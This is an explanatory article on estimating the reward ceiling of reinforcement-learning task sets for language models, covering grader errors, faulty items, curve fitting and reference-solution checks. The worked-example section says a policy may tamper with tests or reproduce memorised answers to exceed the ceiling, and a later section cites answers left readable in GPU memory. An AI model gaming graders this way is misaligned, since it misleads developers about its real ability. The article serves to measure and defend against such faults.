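# Estimating the achievable reward ceiling of a reinforcement-learning task set

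## What a reward ceiling is and what lowers it

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. Developers of large language models now apply this method to large collections of tasks that a computer can mark without human help, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software bugs with tests that a repair must pass. The average reward over the collection often climbs during training and then levels off. The reward ceiling is the average reward that an ideal solver would earn by doing every task correctly as described, under the collection's own limits and marking.

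A flawless task set graded pass or fail has a reward ceiling of 1. Real task sets have lower ceilings because they contain tasks where correct work earns no reward, or earns it only some of the time. A model that levels off at 0.85 still has a good deal to learn if the ceiling is 0.99. But if the ceiling is 0.87, 0.13 of the missing 0.15 is lost to faulty tasks, and training the model to solve tasks correctly will not recover it.

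An item is a single task in the set. It consists of instructions, an environment in which the model works, and a grader, the program that turns an attempt into a reward (much of the literature calls it a "verifier"). Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository frozen at a commit where some tests fail. The environment supplies the operating system and tools, the instructions are to fix the code, and the grader runs the tests. In a spreadsheet item, the grader might compare the finished file with a reference solution, which is supplied with the item and believed by its makers to be correct. Some graders are language models that judge an answer against a key or a list of criteria. The policy is the model being trained, which produces the attempts. The reward curve plots average reward against training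 steps or training compute, and a plateau is a stretch of the curve where further training brings little or no gain.

### What training does with a group of attempts

A reward needs a standard of comparison before an algorithm can use it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that first appeared with the DeepSeekMath model, takes the standard from the policy's own attempts. The policy makes a group of attempts at one item, the grader scores each of them, and the algorithm computes an advantage for every attempt:

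advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and attempts with a negative advantage less probable. An attempt's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with those of other attempts at the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

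If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero and so is the advantage. *BV-Blend* (2026) gives a short proof of this, with a small positive constant in the denominator to keep the division defined. The proof holds whenever all attempts receive the same reward, so eight passes provide no more signal than eight failures. The training system in *DAPO* (2025), a joint project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore samples extra items and discards every group whose attempts all passed or all failed.

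A run can make no progress, even without a bug, if the task is too hard for the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one such run, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. No attempt passed, so no group produced a gradient, the signal that sets the direction in which training changes the model.

How often this happens depends on the success rate. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, eight independent attempts all fail 92% of the time; at 5%, they all fail 66% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want items on which at least 2–3% of attempts pass, or at least one attempt in 64 or 128. One founder of an environment company also worried that a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible, unless another person has solved it blind. This is the central difficulty in estimating the ceiling, because an item beyond the policy's ability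 and an item that no correct work could pass both get zero reward on every attempt, and the rewards alone are not enough to distinguish them.

### Why a reward curve flattens

An item is broken if a fault in its instructions, environment, reference answer or grader keeps its reward from tracking whether the work is correct. Broken items that reject correct work lower the ceiling. A reward curve can flatten because the policy is near the ceiling and has little left to gain, but it can also flatten well below the ceiling. The policy may lack the ability, or it may never find a solution it is capable of. The training method may be faulty, or attempts may run out of time or tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes). *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, concludes that an all-fail score is useful only once its source is known.

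Unless someone gives the policy some help, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the ability to solve a problem or has only failed to find a solution. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems 64 times, and it never solved 147 of them. They then trained the model with GRPO for 1,200 steps and tracked its pass@8 on those 147 problems. (Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at an item earns the reward, averaged over items.) Pass@8 rose to about 24% by step 300–400 and stayed there, and at the end of training the model still failed to solve more than three quarters of the problems.

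The untrained model did much better with hints. Zhu and Han had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write out its reasoning on each problem, and they revealed a growing share of it:

| Share of the stronger model's reasoning revealed | Pass@8 on the 147 problems |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

The last row is weak evidence about ability, since a model given the whole solution can nearly copy the result. It is better evidence that a right answer earns the reward on most of the problems. The second row is more informative about ability. A model that can finish about a third of the problems when given help with the start already had much of the skill but was failing at the first steps. The stronger model failed on 11 of the 147 problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether those are very hard or have wrong answer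 keys.

Some of the benefit remained after the hints were removed. On 22 held-out problems of the same kind, the success rate of single unaided attempts was 31.8% after training that withdrew the hints step by step, compared with 23.9% after plain GRPO on the full set. The difference amounts to fewer than two problems, so it is weak evidence.

Making a model's attempts more varied is a poor substitute for such help. In *POPE* (2026), ordinary training of a Qwen3-4B-Instruct model on hard problems eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Standard methods for encouraging exploration earned reward on a similar share, while the randomness of the model's output rose sharply. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests a path-finding task on a graph with ten paths of ten nodes leading out from a centre. Four training methods earned no reward, even though two of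 them ran for about five times as long as the others. The base model never produced a correct path by chance, so there was nothing to reinforce. On a smaller graph, with three paths of three nodes, the model began with a success rate of about 20% and could learn the task, so a bug in the code is unlikely to explain the zeros.

Faults in the training method can limit a policy just as much. DAPO reports that an initial GRPO run brought the Qwen2.5-32B base model to 30 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and that the same base model reached 50 after a series of changes to the method. One of these changed the cap on how far an update may raise the probability of a token. Under the usual setting, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 at most, while one at 0.9 has no effective cap. Unusual tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, common ones come to dominate,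 and the attempts within a group grow nearly identical. Identical attempts earn identical rewards, so there are more zero-signal groups. AIME was the test set, not the training set, so the 20-point gain doesn't directly measure training reward. Still, it shows that a plateau under one training recipe may not be the limit of the model, let alone of the items.

Time and token limits lower the ceiling only when correct work cannot fit inside them, because the ideal solver works under the same limits as the policy. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which an attempt that exhausts its token budget ends and receives no reward for correctness. DAPO's default likewise penalized truncated answers, even those with sound reasoning, and leaving them out of the updates raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. The Beam report also notes that in competitive programming,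 a time limit set for a fast language such as C++ can make a sound task impossible in Python, so Reflection AI excluded tasks from Python when a reference solution ran too slowly. If a correct solution fits within the limit but the policy writes too much, the limit explains the plateau without lowering the ceiling.

### The ceiling as a weighted average

The reward ceiling C is a sum over items:

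C = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of item i in the average, the weights sum to 1, and cᵢ is the expected reward of correct work on that item. If all N items count equally, each weight is 1/N. Training mixtures rarely have equal weights or stay fixed. Beam's mixture changed five times during the run, and each change alters the weights, so it can also move the ceiling.

If the reward is either 0 or 1, cᵢ equals 1 minus the item's false-negative rate, the probability that the grader rejects a correct attempt. DAPO's rule gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct attempt earns 1 − 2b on average, where b is the false-negative rate. Reflection AI also penalizes length, so a correct answer can score below the maximum even if the item has no flaws.

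The definition also assumes that the ideal solver knows the subject thoroughly but has not read the hidden tests. So if a test accepts only one of two equally valid designs, cᵢ depends on how often a competent solver following the instructions would pick the accepted one.

A real policy is sometimes wrong, and then the grader can err in the other direction too. Let p be the probability that an attempt at an item is truly correct, b the false-negative rate, and a the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the grader accepts an incorrect attempt. Correct attempts occur with probability p and earn the reward with probability 1 − b. Incorrect ones occur with probability 1 − p and slip through with probability a. Hence

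observed reward = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, b = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the observed reward is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56, slightly below the true reward of 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation by treating the grader as a noisy channel between the true reward and the recorded one. Solving for p gives p = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b), provided that a + b < 1.

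When p = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − b, which is cᵢ. The false-positive rate drops out because a solver that is always correct never submits a wrong answer that a lenient grader could accept.

The formula is exact for a single item with steady error rates. Using it on a whole set with average rates is riskier. Cai and colleagues state that their model assumes error rates do not vary with the item or the answer, but in practice they vary a great deal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, cites one grader that rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

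Measuring the grader's false-negative rate on the policy's correct attempts can give the wrong ceiling, because items the policy solves more often count for more. Suppose half the items are easy, with p = 0.9 and b = 0, half are hard, with p = 0.3 and b = 0.4, and there are no false positives. The ceiling is the average of 1 and 0.6, which is 0.8. But three quarters of the policy's correct attempts come from easy items, so the grader rejects only 10% of the correct attempts overall, which suggests a ceiling of 0.9. The error rate has to be averaged over items, with the weights wᵢ.

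A low ceiling does not by itself prevent learning. In an experiment by Lv that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, so correct work would have earned 0.6 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The ceiling limits what correct work can contribute to the reward curve, but how much skill the policy acquires on the way there depends on other things, including the kind of error and the model.

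### Faults in items

Faults differ in what they do to cᵢ, and one common fault does nothing to it.

| Fault | What happens to correct work | cᵢ with a 0-or-1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Passes only if it matches a detail that the instructions leave open | The share of correct solutions that happen to match |
| Missing requirement | Fails a test for behaviour that the instructions omit | Near 0, unless the surroundings reveal the requirement |
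| Misleading instructions | Fails because it does what the instructions ask | Near 0 |
| Wrong reference answer | Fails because the grader compares it with an error | 0 |
| Broken environment | Cannot finish, or cannot run | 0, or the share of runs in which the environment works |
| Unstable test | Passes on some runs and fails on others | The pass rate over repeated runs |
| Weak test | Passes | 1 |

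OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one of two audits in which the company found many such faults, describes a good example of an overly strict test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. One task is to make a diagram-making tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the original programmer chose and that does not appear in the instructions. A repair that does everything asked but gives the function a different name fails with an import error.

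Mathematics graders can also reject correct answers, because the same number can be written in many forms. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Reflection AI found that judging models were inconsistent about whether to accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, and that a solver's answer could differ from the reference merely because the solver used 9.8 instead of 9.81 for gravitational acceleration. The company rewrote such questions to specify the units, precision and constants.

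Rejections of this sort depend on the form of the answer. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy can learn to avoid such errors, which it cannot do with random ones. The reward can then rise above a ceiling computed from a typical spread of correct answers, without any cheating. Whether such a habit counts as "correct work as described" is arguable, so anyone reporting an estimate should state whether they count it.

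Requirements often go missing because of how people assemble coding items. One SWE-bench Verified item comes from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues with a single function. The tests cover all three issues but the instructions describe only one, so models often made the described repair correctly and then failed the other tests. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the newer benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, counts a vague prompt as underspecified only if the hidden tests enforce something that a solver could not reasonably infer. It has a separate category for misleading prompts, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. A thorough solver may recover a missing requirement from the surrounding code, but thoroughness doesn't help when an instruction contradicts the tests, because following the instruction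 more faithfully makes failure more likely.

If an item's reference answer is wrong, a correct answer earns no reward, so cᵢ is 0. A policy that gives the same wrong answer as the key still earns the full reward of 1.

The environment faults that Reflection AI lists are websites that the model cannot reach, memory and time limits that are too strict, and trouble with the sandbox, the isolated computer in which an attempt runs. The environment can also make rewards unstable. In the original SWE-bench, some tests could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version. Rewards are also unstable when a judging model gives different rewards to the same answer, and cᵢ is then a fraction between 0 and 1.

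Weak tests are the fault most likely to cause errors in a ceiling estimate, because they raise scores without lowering the ceiling. OpenAI calls them low-coverage tests, meaning tests that check the requested feature so thinly that incomplete fixes pass. Correct fixes also pass, so cᵢ stays at 1, but the false-positive rate rises, which raises the score of a policy that is often wrong. At p = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0, the observed reward is 0.65 and the ceiling is still 1. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, because the original tests had let wrong programs through. Subtracting the share of items with weak tests from 1 therefore gives a ceiling that is too low.

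People who build task sets have good reason to remove both kinds of fault and often count them together, so this mistake is easy to make. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found both kinds in one collection of command-line environments. Leaked answers and missing checks rewarded unfinished work, while wrong reference answers and over-specified checks gave correct work zero. Reflection AI defines the quality of a task as the absence of noise in its reward, which covers errors in both directions. That is a sensible rule for filtering, but the share of items that fail it is not the distance from the ceiling to 1. The categories also overlap, and OpenAI's reviewers often gave an item several labels. Where a test is too strict on one point and too lax on another, only the strictness counts towards cᵢ.

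### A worked example, and the maximum by any means

Take 1,000 items of equal weight with rewards of 0 or 1. On 80 of them correct work can never pass. On 50 the tests are unstable and correct work passes half the time. The remaining 870 accept correct work every time. The ceiling is

C = (80 × 0 + 50 × 0.5 + 870 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.895

Faulty items make up 13% of the set, but the ceiling is 0.895, only 0.105 below 1, because the unstable items still yield half their reward. If 100 of the other 870 items turned out to have weak tests, the ceiling would still be 0.895.

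Yet a policy can score higher than that, because "impossible" here means impossible for correct work that follows the instructions. A policy may have seen the original repair during earlier training and reproduce it, including the unstated function name. Such exposure to tasks or answers is called contamination. A policy may also guess the wrong answer in a faulty key, or tamper with the tests. The maximum by any means is the highest average reward obtainable if shortcuts, memorised answers and lucky guesses all count. It has the same form as the ceiling, with cᵢ replaced by the best expected reward that any kind of attempt can earn on the item.

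Suppose that such means give a 40% chance of passing each of the 80 impossible items, and that nothing else changes. They add 80 × 0.4 = 32 expected passes:

maximum by any means = (32 + 25 + 870) / 1,000 = 0.927

If tampering could also make the 50 unstable tests pass every time, the figure would be 0.952. Tampering can't raise the reward on the 870 sound items, whether their tests are weak or strong, because correct work already earns the full reward there. Any excess over the ceiling must therefore come from items on which correct work earns less than 1. This has happened in practice with GPT-5.2, which solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination.

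The distinction also changes how to interpret a plateau below the ceiling. Suppose the policy levels off at 0.85 on these 1,000 items. It is then 0.15 below the naive maximum of 1 but only 0.045 below the ceiling. But if it passes the impossible items 40% of the time, 0.032 of its score comes from them, correct work accounts for at most 0.818, and at least 0.077 remains to be learned. The average is 0.85 in both cases, so only per-item rewards could distinguish them.

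## What the reward curve can and cannot show

The obvious estimate of the reward ceiling is the height at which the reward curve flattens. A more careful estimate comes from fitting a formula to the curve and calculating where it would level off if training continued indefinitely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested such a formula in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments.

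### The saturating curve

The formula is

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the training compute used so far, and R_C is the average pass rate at that point. R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches but never reaches, so A − R_0 is the most that training could add under this formula. C_mid is the compute at which training has added half of that amount, because the denominator is 2 when C = C_mid. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

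Khatri and colleagues trained mostly on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems. They held out 1,000 problems at random. Every 100 training steps, the policy attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the average pass rate became one point on the curve. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from the fit, when reward rises fast and does not yet follow the formula. They then paired every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800, in steps of 0.005, with each of 100 values of C_mid. For each pair they fitted B, and they kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

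Khatri and colleagues' longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.645, and measurements from the second half stayed close to that curve. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.710 and predicted the results well up to 45,000. Across three repeats of one recipe, A varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences within 0.02 as noise.

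This is good evidence that the formula describes those runs, but a weaker test of forecasting than the doubling of compute suggests. Under the fitted values for the long run (B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), the policy had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered only about 5% of the gain.

The estimated ceiling also depends heavily on which formula is fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a power law, R_C = A − D / C^B with D a constant, to the same data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve gave an asymptote of 0.645 and the power law gave 1.0. When they dropped the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645, but the power law gave 0.74. They reject the power law because the real curve flattened near 0.65. That is a fair reason, but they knew it only because they had completed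 the long run. Their search for the S-shaped curve also could not have returned an asymptote above 0.80.

### Why the asymptote is not the ceiling

Even a perfectly fitted A describes one model, trained by one method on one body of data. Rounding errors can lower it. Large training systems use one program to generate attempts and another to compute the updates, and small numerical differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These differences disturb learning because the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues raised the precision of the calculations in the model's final layer to 32 bits, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The problems, answer keys and grader stayed the same, so a developer who had seen only the lower plateau and blamed the task set would have been wrong.

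The loss function, the formula that turns advantages into an update, had a similar effect. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, reached a much higher asymptote than DAPO's. Within DAPO's loss, the cap on how far an update may raise a token's probability changed A as well: the asymptote rose as the cap loosened, up to a point, and then fell. Other changes moved it too:

| Change | A before | A after |
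|---|---|---|
| Higher precision in the final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Batch size from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Token budget from about 14,000 to 32,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout in place of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The longer token budget may have raised the ceiling itself along with the plateau, if some correct solutions need more than 14,000 tokens.

These effects do not simply add together. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices in one recipe, switching back to the lower precision or to DAPO's loss made little difference to A on the 8-billion-parameter model, though the higher precision still helped on Scout. So a developer cannot correct a plateau by adding a fixed amount for each known weakness in the method.

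The model's earlier training matters at least as much. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could control everything a model had seen. They trained small models on records of human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution. Ten of the models had 20 million parameters each but differed in how much they had learned from the games. Their fitted asymptotes on the same puzzles ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning tended to have higher asymptotes.

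A plateau gives a lower bound on the ceiling. If a policy earns 0.47 by solving puzzles correctly, the ceiling of that puzzle set is at least 0.47, and the model that stopped at 0.12 was far below it. Likewise, Scout's result implies a ceiling of at least about 0.7 for the Polaris sample. The bound holds only if the passes reflect correct work, since false positives and memorised answers also raise the curve. The curve gives no upper bound, because a better model or method might score higher.

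### Disputes over extrapolation

Most runs stop well before 100,000 GPU-hours, and then even the asymptote of the run itself is uncertain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one:

R_C = R_0 + B_lin × log(C / C_ref)

This is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. B_lin is its slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R_0. It has no asymptote, so at high enough compute it predicts pass rates above 1.

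Cheng and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems added. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line to each run's scores on outside tests, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.981 for the S-shaped curve and 0.982 for the straight line. Beyond step 200, the two fits diverged. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

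The fitted asymptotes were correspondingly imprecise. On AIME 2024, A was 0.361 after mathematics-only training and 0.466 after mixed training from the same starting model. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, Cheng and colleagues fitted an asymptote of 0.485 for the mixed run when they measured compute in GPU-hours, and 0.380 when they counted training steps. The score at step 200 was 0.367, so the first fit implies almost 12 points of further gain and the second about one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such values do not establish long-run performance ceilings.

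Shen and colleagues met the same problem in their chess experiments. Most of their runs covered only the part of the curve before it saturates, where the data hardly constrain A. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for a usable fit, and they estimate that the larger ones would have needed about ten times as much compute per run. They also derive the slope of the S-shaped curve, in reward gained per tenfold increase in compute:

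slope = B × ln(10) × (R_C − R_0) × (A − R_C) / (A − R_0)

The slope is close to zero both when R_C is near R_0 and when it is near A, so a run that has barely begun to learn can look as flat as one that has finished.

Khatri and colleagues' method needs a stable training recipe, so they do not claim that it works on every run. Several common recipes broke down before they saturated. At a batch size of 768, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of attempts were truncated for running out of tokens, and performance then fell without recovering. The share of truncated attempts is easy to record, so it is worth checking before attributing a flat or falling curve to the items.

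The two studies disagree less than it appears. Khatri and colleagues measured progress in very long runs, on problems drawn from the training collection. Cheng and colleagues used outside tests and much shorter runs, and they too found the forecasts most reliable in mathematics. Anyone with a short run should fit both formulas. If the formulas give similar curves over the observed data but different forecasts beyond it, the run does not yet show where reward will level off.

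### Which average to plot

The average reward that a training system logs by default is often the wrong one to read, because it usually covers the items in the latest batch. Many systems choose those items based on the policy's performance.

Suppose that a set has 100 items. The policy always passes 40, never passes 30, and passes the other 30 half the time, so its true average is 0.55. A system that discards groups without a learning signal, as DAPO does, keeps almost nothing but the last 30 items and logs an average near 0.5. If the policy then masters 20 of those 30, its true average rises to 0.65, but the logged curve stays flat at about 0.5 because the system now keeps only the 10 items that the policy still passes half the time.

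A rule that retires easy items can even make the training average fall as the policy improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any training problem once the policy passed it at least 90% of the time. On the same 100 items, that rule leaves 60 items with an average of 0.25 at the start. After the policy has mastered 20 more, 40 remain, with an average of 0.125. In their experiments, both kinds of filtering raised the asymptote on the held-out problems, so the filters helped learning but made the training average useless as a measure of it.

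Changing the mixture of tasks has a similar effect. A policy that passes 80% of mathematics items and 40% of coding items averages 0.6 if the two are equally common. If the developer raises coding to three quarters of the mixture, the same policy's average drops to 0.5.

A fixed held-out set avoids these distortions if the weights, token budget, sampling settings and grader also stay fixed. It should be a random sample of the task set whose ceiling is in question. An outside test is a poor substitute because its scores can stagnate while the held-out pass rate is still rising, as happened in some of Khatri and colleagues' runs with small batches. Even a random sample of 1,000 equally weighted items gives an average with a standard error of up to 0.016 from the choice of items. This error shifts the whole curve up or down, so a smooth curve can still be too high or too low.

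It also helps to plot the average reward on a fixed sample of training items, measured the same way. If this average keeps rising after the held-out average stops, the policy may be memorising answers.

### Success rates item by item

An average reward of 0.75 can come from a policy that always passes three quarters of the items and never passes the rest, or from one that passes every item three quarters of the time. These cases suggest different problems, and a histogram of per-item success rates can tell them apart.

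When the pass rates cluster at 0 and 1, the lost reward is concentrated in an identifiable group of items, some of which may be broken. Suppose the policy always passes 70% of the items, never passes 20%, and passes the remaining 10% half the time. If the 20% are all broken and everything else is sound, the ceiling is 0.80. If they are only hard, the ceiling is 1. The histogram narrows the question to that 20% of the set but doesn't show whether those items are broken or hard.

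When pass rates are spread between 0 and 1, the grader accepts at least some attempts at each item. The policy probably has the skill but uses it unreliably, so more training might help. However, a test that is unstable or too strict also produces intermediate rates, even for a perfect solver. Grading one saved attempt repeatedly would reveal whether the test is unstable, but not whether it is too strict.

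Success rates clustered near 0 and 1 are weak evidence of broken items, because training itself causes clustering. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), 128 attempts per task showed a wide spread of success rates for the base version of gemma-4-31B. After further training, most of the tasks with intermediate success rates were either always solved or never solved. The extent of clustering also depends on the training method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three methods using the same small starting model and the same items from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, over 50 passes through the data. GRPO and a related method called RLOO pushed success rates towards 0 or 1, while the new method, MaxRL, kept them spread out. In *CurveRL* (2026), two Qwen3 models also solved more of their training items at least occasionally under MaxRL than under GRPO,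 and the gap widened after the early phase of training.

One reason is that training can strengthen a mistake. On harder chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes uncovered a correct move that the model had almost never chosen, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move that it already preferred. When training reinforces a wrong move, the success rate can fall to zero even if nothing is wrong with the puzzle.

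*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines competition problems that a base model had solved exactly once in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, 44–59% of these problems went unsolved in one group of model pairs and 30% in another, while the typical success rate on the rest rose several-fold. Chance may account for much of the 44–59% and all of the 30%, because a model whose success rate on a problem stayed at 1 in 128 would still fail all of 128 new attempts about 37% of the time.

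Cheng and colleagues give an example that chance cannot explain. A programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs ran quickly because it sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and coding, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote ran out of time. Someone who saw only the trained model's results would have had good reason to suspect that the problem was faulty.

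The reverse also happens. The model Gemma-3-12B-IT failed all 1,024 attempts at a planning problem about moving coloured boxes to their targets. After training on mathematics, it succeeded 749 times.

Low success rates at the start of training are also a poor guide to which items the model cannot learn to solve. *Where Groups Split* (2026) used a predictive score to divide problems with matching initial pass rates into two halves, then trained Qwen3-1.7B on each half separately. For the mathematics problems with the lowest initial pass rates, training on one half led to an accuracy of 0.401, and training on the other led to 0.328.

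The number of attempts per item limits what a histogram can show. Sixteen attempts are enough to estimate the average over 1,000 items, but an item with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. The bar at zero therefore contains many items that the policy can sometimes pass. With 128 attempts, such an item would almost never be in that bar.

### Two models on the same items

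A second model, preferably a stronger one, helps sort the items that the first model never solves. Both models attempt every item under the same limits, and the developer compares their success rates on each item.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Likely reading | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never passes | Often passes | The item is sound and the weaker model lacks the skill | The stronger model may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut |
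| Never passes | Never passes | The item is broken or too hard for both | Similar models can share a blind spot |
| Often passes | Never passes | The grader rewards a mistake, through a weak test or a wrong key | The stronger model may have lost a good method during training |
| Passes about half the time | Passes about half the time | The grader is unstable or too strict | Both models may have the same partial skill |

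The programming problem about pairs of numbers shows why the third pattern should be interpreted carefully. The trained model averaged higher on that test, 31.6% against 19.7%, but the untrained model got this problem right and the grader made no error.

In *Distributional Clarity* (2026), two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and OctoThinker-8B, made 256 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem after training with DAPO. The problems that both solved at least once made up 71.4% of those Qwen solved and 90.9% of those OctoThinker solved. For every ten shared problems, Qwen alone solved about four others and OctoThinker alone solved about one. Qwen also succeeded more often on most of the shared problems. OctoThinker's lower average therefore came partly from problems it never solved and partly from unreliability on problems it could solve, and faulty problems are a poor explanation for either.

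If two models each fail 20% of the items for unrelated reasons, their failures should overlap on about 4% of the set. If they overlap on 15%, something common to those items is responsible. It may be a fault in the items, but difficulty produces the same overlap, since hard items are hard for most models. Overlap is weaker evidence when the two models share a base model or training data, because they are likely to have learned the same mistakes.

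## Running reference solutions through the grader

A reference solution helps tell a broken item from a hard one because its reward does not depend on any model's ability. If the grader rejects a correct solution, the item is broken. Running a finished solution also takes little compute, so every item in a set can be checked this way.

### The procedure

The developer first restores the item's starting state in a fresh copy of the environment. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend clearing all data left over from earlier tasks. They cite KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks that left correct answers in GPU memory, where an agent could read them. Leftover state can also make a reference solution pass for the wrong reason, for instance because an earlier run installed a package it needs.

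The next step is to apply the reference solution under the policy's memory, time and network limits, and to submit it the same way as in training. This matters most in coding, where the grader often runs outside the sandbox in which the model worked. The training system extracts the model's changes as a patch, a file listing the lines added and removed, and applies it to a clean copy of the code. If the extraction leaves out newly created files, a correct repair can work in the original sandbox but fail after submission. Reflection AI therefore ran its coding tasks through the same extraction, separate grading environment and resource limits that it used in training.

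The grader then marks the submission, and the developer records the reward along with any crash or timeout. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), a study of mathematics graders, counts crashes separately from rejections. Doing the same makes sense here, because the two need different repairs.

Finally, the developer repeats the whole cycle from a fresh starting state, because one run can miss an unstable grader. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excluded a task from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because its grader gave opposite verdicts on the same submission over 27 runs.

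The developer also needs an empty run, which follows the same steps but submits no work. It should earn zero, but sometimes it earns more. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses succeeded 38% of the time, more often than an agent built on GPT-4o. Yin and colleagues found three SWE-bench tasks on which doing nothing could pass. The grader parsed part of the test output incorrectly and gave full credit when it counted no tests.

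An empty run that passes is a false positive, so it doesn't lower the ceiling. But it makes the reference's pass useless as evidence, since a grader that accepts everything will accept the reference too. An empty run should score zero on most items. The exceptions include airline tasks where the agent should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and leaving the booking unchanged is correct. The grader for these tasks must also check something else, such as whether the agent looked up the ticket rules.

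Coding items have a version of both runs built in, since running the tests on the original code amounts to an empty run. A fail-to-pass test fails on the original code and passes after the reference repair, so it checks for the requested change. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, so it catches repairs that break something else. Reflection AI required its coding tasks to have both kinds of test. It also made new tasks by removing a feature from a working code repository and asking for it back. The remaining tests had to pass after the removal, and the new tests had to fail without the feature and pass once the original code was restored.

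### How much five passes prove

For terminal tasks, Reflection AI required the reference script to earn 1.0 in all five attempts and a script that did nothing to earn 0.0 in all five. The filter is reasonable, but passing it proves less about any single task than it seems to.

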